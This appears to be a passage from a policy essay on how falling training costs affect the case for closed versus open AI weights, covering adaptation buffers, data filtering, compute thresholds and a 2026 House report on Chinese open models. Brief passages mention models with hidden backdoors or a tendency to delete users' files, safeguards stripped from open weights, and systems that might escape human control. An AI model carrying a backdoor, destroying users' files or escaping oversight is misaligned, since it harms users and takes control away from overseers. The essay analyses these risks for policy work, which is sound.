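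Seger and colleagues thought developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as access for researchers and auditors, gradual release, and more democratic oversight. Those measures would work fairly well for scrutiny, but would not give a company like Airbnb a model that its supplier cannot take away.

### What cheaper training does to the case for closure

A company cannot withhold a capability from the world forever by keeping its own weights closed. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can monitor the most advanced systems by focusing on the few companies with enormous computing clusters. It is much harder to stop everyone from getting help with a smallpox weapon, because the cost of that help keeps falling after the first model can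 provide it.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Even real uranium, which is a physical bottleneck, has been very hard to control. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation as part of the effort.

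The table shows how many months a group with a given budget would have to wait before it could train a model that costs $100 million today. It assumes that costs fall 4.5-fold a year (threefold from methods and 1.49-fold from chips) and that any sudden gain reaches everyone at once.

| Budget for the run | No sudden gain | After a tenfold gain | After a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
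| $1 million | 37 | 18 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 55 | 37 | 18 |
| $10,000 | 74 | 55 | 37 |

A tenfold gain shortens each wait by about a year and a half, and a hundredfold gain by about three years. Either gain eliminates the delay for a well-funded company. Someone with $10,000 would still wait about three years after the larger gain, which is a long time if the concern is a terrorist group rather than a rival company. But the table applies only to groups that have to train the model themselves.

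Safeguards on a closed model still work as training gets cheaper, but they protect less, because users who are refused can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. How much it helps to be able to withdraw a model depends on what is wrong with it. If the problem is a dangerous ability, withdrawal helps only briefly, because other developers' models will soon have the same ability. If the problem is a fault in one particular model, such as a hidden backdoor or a tendency to delete users' files, withdrawal removes it, even after a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

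The commercial argument for closed development depends on customers paying for the newest abilities. The price of a given ability already falls about 13-fold a year, so a closed developer can't rely for long on revenue from what its models could do last year. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

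OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026 despite heavy use of open models. Both can happen because companies like Airbnb use open models for routine work without paying the models' developers. A shared tenfold efficiency gain would cut the price of everything today's models can do, but it would also give the leaders new abilities to sell. Their income would be in danger if most customers decided they didn't need those abilities.

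Cheaper training also weakens part of the case for openness. If ten companies can afford to train a model, customers can choose between competing suppliers even if every leader stays closed. But those companies would be supplying abilities that the leaders had some time ago. Efficiency gains that everyone shares leave the leaders with the same compute advantage, so control over the newest abilities stays about as concentrated as before, and outsiders have just as much reason to want to inspect them.

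### Using the lead to prepare defenses

If closed development can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, its value depends on what people do during the delay. Leading developers discover such an ability some time before malicious users get it. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the "critical period", and Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". During it, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

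Pilz and colleagues want developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results with governments, which could require this by law. The leading developers can then use their better models for defense. Even when followers' models are almost as capable, the leaders have enough chips to run many more copies of their own.

They also see obstacles. Defensive work may not be profitable, in which case governments would have to pay for it. A system that defends a power company may need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person, which creates risks. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might require monitoring their private messages.

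Toner thinks defenders should do much more than set good AI against bad AI. In cybersecurity, a government could help the operators of water and power systems rework their security, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological threats, it could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and fund vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many different viruses. (Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these as illustrations.)

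Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, and Toner considers the existing lag between closed models and their open equivalents valuable for that reason. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting an ability earlier, so that preparations begin before any model has it. Efficiency gains shorten the lag, but they do not reduce the time gained by a good forecast.

In hacking, the buffer has recently been about five months. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months. After five months, 18% are still vulnerable. If a faster follower cuts the buffer to two and a half months, 42% are still vulnerable when it ends. So a shorter buffer can still prevent a lot of harm, but halving it more than doubles the number of computers left vulnerable.

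A sudden gain would be worse than a steady one. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, a follower five months behind has about a third of the leader's. A tenfold gain shared by everyone would take the follower well past the leader's old level, and the buffer for existing abilities would shrink to the time the follower needs for a new training run. The leader would also make about ten months of normal progress at once and might discover several new dangerous abilities together. Each would have its own buffer, but defenders would have to prepare for all of them at the same time, a situation Toner is pessimistic about.

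Epoch AI also examined the relationship between open models and software security in October 2026.

Defenders already face this threat. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a series of breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Under Kapoor and colleagues' test, how much blame the open model deserves depends partly on how much of this the attacker could have done with older tools.

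### When attack is easier than defense

The plan to use the lead for defense is weakest where an attack takes less time or effort than the response. Pilz and colleagues give the example that even a very good model for predicting protein shapes may not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

In software, a defender can sometimes write a fix within hours of finding a flaw and send it to millions of machines. A new vaccine needs trials and factories, and people have to agree to take it. If that takes a year, a five-month buffer is too short unless the work began at least seven months before the first model gained the dangerous ability. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, and hospitals can stockpile masks, without knowing the particular threat. Such measures are the most useful preparations in a field where attack is easier than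 defense, because they are ready before the buffer starts.

A dangerous biology model might also need less compute than a large language model. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. At the prices used for a GPT-4-sized run, training it would cost a few hundred dollars. If a specialised model of this size could help someone design a weapon, closed developers would never have had much control over it, and a further hundredfold efficiency gain would hardly matter.

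Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to restrict abilities that favor attackers so strongly that no defense would work, possibly including a halt to research in specific areas. They admit that this may not be enough. Delay is most valuable in these fields because it postpones losses that nobody can prevent, but it is also hardest to rely on there because people can't use the extra time to develop a defense.

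Toner makes an exception for systems that might escape human control. Societies have long adapted to new weapons in the wrong hands, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers could hardly use a model for defense if they can't control it. If a responsible company built such a model and decided not to deploy it, cheaper training would eventually let someone less careful build another.

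### Whether training costs matter once weights are public

Supporters of closed development can reply that the cost of training a model matters less than the cost of downloading one, which is almost nothing. When a company publishes a $100 million model, every group in the table above can get it the same day, including the one with $10,000 that would otherwise wait six years. Not publishing therefore blocks the fastest way for an ability to spread, and no plausible efficiency gain would make training a model as cheap as copying one.

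Keeping a model closed stops others from getting it from the company that trained it first, but everyone can get the same capability as soon as any developer publishes an equally capable model. How long that takes depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish. If the first model cost $100 million to train, a developer with $10 million could match it after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

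Suppose each developer that can train a particular model has a 10% chance of publishing it within a year, and they decide independently. With three such developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 27%. If one of them promises not to, the chance falls to 19%. With 30 developers, the chance is 95.8%, and the same promise lowers it only to 95.3%. An efficiency gain that lets more developers train the model can therefore leave one company's restraint with almost no effect on whether the model is published.

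Only a few companies can yet train a model near the frontier, so one company's decision can matter a great deal, as Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Developers also do not decide independently. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, a step that could affect most of the leading open developers at once. One American company's decision not to publish a model matters more if others are likely to follow, and much less if Chinese developers will publish an equivalent model a few months later anyway.

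### Delayed release

A developer can delay publishing a model instead of withholding it permanently. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse. But in August, two students at Brown University published their own version of the largest model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This removed much of the delay's effect more than two months before OpenAI released its largest version.

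As training gets cheaper, a fixed delay before release will often outlast its purpose, so it should be shortened. A more flexible rule is to publish a model once an equally capable open one exists. By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, this adds very little risk, because attackers already have something as good. It also adds little competition, although it gives researchers another model to study.

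Moonshot let customers use Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, 12 days before it published the weights. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its benchmark results until the weights were published. Twelve days is long enough to notice some early misuse, but too short to prepare a country's banks for a better hacking tool.

### Removing dangerous material from training

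Moonshot also tried to make the weights themselves less dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But the filtered model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

This may be partly because hacking has much in common with ordinary programming. Maier says the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. If so, the filtering could not have removed what the base model had already learned, and any practice at finding bugs would also have made the model better at exploiting them.

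Filtering may work better for narrower knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt or let them search for it.

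That amount of further training takes only about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which would cost about $27 at the compute price used above. An attacker's main difficulty would be finding the right text and knowing how to use it, so cheaper compute does little to weaken this kind of filtering. More seriously, filtering protects only the models whose developers choose to do it, and cheaper training makes it easier for someone else to build a model without the filter.

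### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

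Efficiency gains make any fixed compute threshold a less accurate guide to a model's abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute, is just below the EU threshold on Epoch AI's estimate, while GPT-5 is well above it. After another tenfold gain, a model with the same abilities would be far below the threshold. The law lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

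It is less clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. To keep covering the same abilities while methods improve threefold a year, it would have to fall from 10<sup>25</sup> to about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> in four years. A run of that size costs around $270,000 at today's prices, so regulators would have to deal with many small companies and universities. To keep covering only the leaders, the threshold would have to rise, because their training runs keep growing. In Toner's terms, a compute threshold works for targeting the frontier but is a poor way to control a fixed capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute only as a first filter to find models that deserve closer examination.

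Efficiency gains would also make it harder to oversee who uses the chips. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their large customers are and shut down models that cause harm. Cloud companies have refused customers before, as when Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Few customers rent enough chips for a $100 million training run, so checking them all is easy. After a hundredfold efficiency gain, a few hundred chips would be enough to train an equally capable model, and many ordinary businesses rent that many.

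### The House report on Chinese open models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. It focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. One aim, according to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), was to find out whether American companies have to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

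The report concludes that they largely do, because no American open model offers the price and performance that customers want. It compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. It also alleges that Chinese developers copy American models, and warns that testing may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

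The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because a downloaded model keeps working without its maker, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But replacing a model takes effort. DoorDash, which had deployed 25 Chinese model families, estimated it would need six months to replace one that was part of a larger system. Companies that want later versions may also face new terms, since some Chinese developers' licenses now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

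The chairmen also write that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. Their main evidence is that GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview by five months in building complete attacks, which is serious but not very different from six months.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations, which include an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers and to use their models. They do not propose the general ban on Chinese models that the startups had feared in July.

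Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that the report was important because it explained the risk of not competing seriously in low-cost open models. He expects companies to ignore security for a lower price, as they have before. Chinese experts had already dismissed the investigation as politically driven in August, saying in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

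The recommendation to build American alternatives already had support. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbor for open weights. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Trump administration was also considering a milder measure, which would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

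An American open model would give companies an open model from a supplier the US government trusts. It would not reduce the risk of misuse, because a hacker could download it and remove its safeguards as easily and cheaply as with GLM-5.3. Giving the model's developers federal computing time would also help them catch up with the closed leaders sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare.
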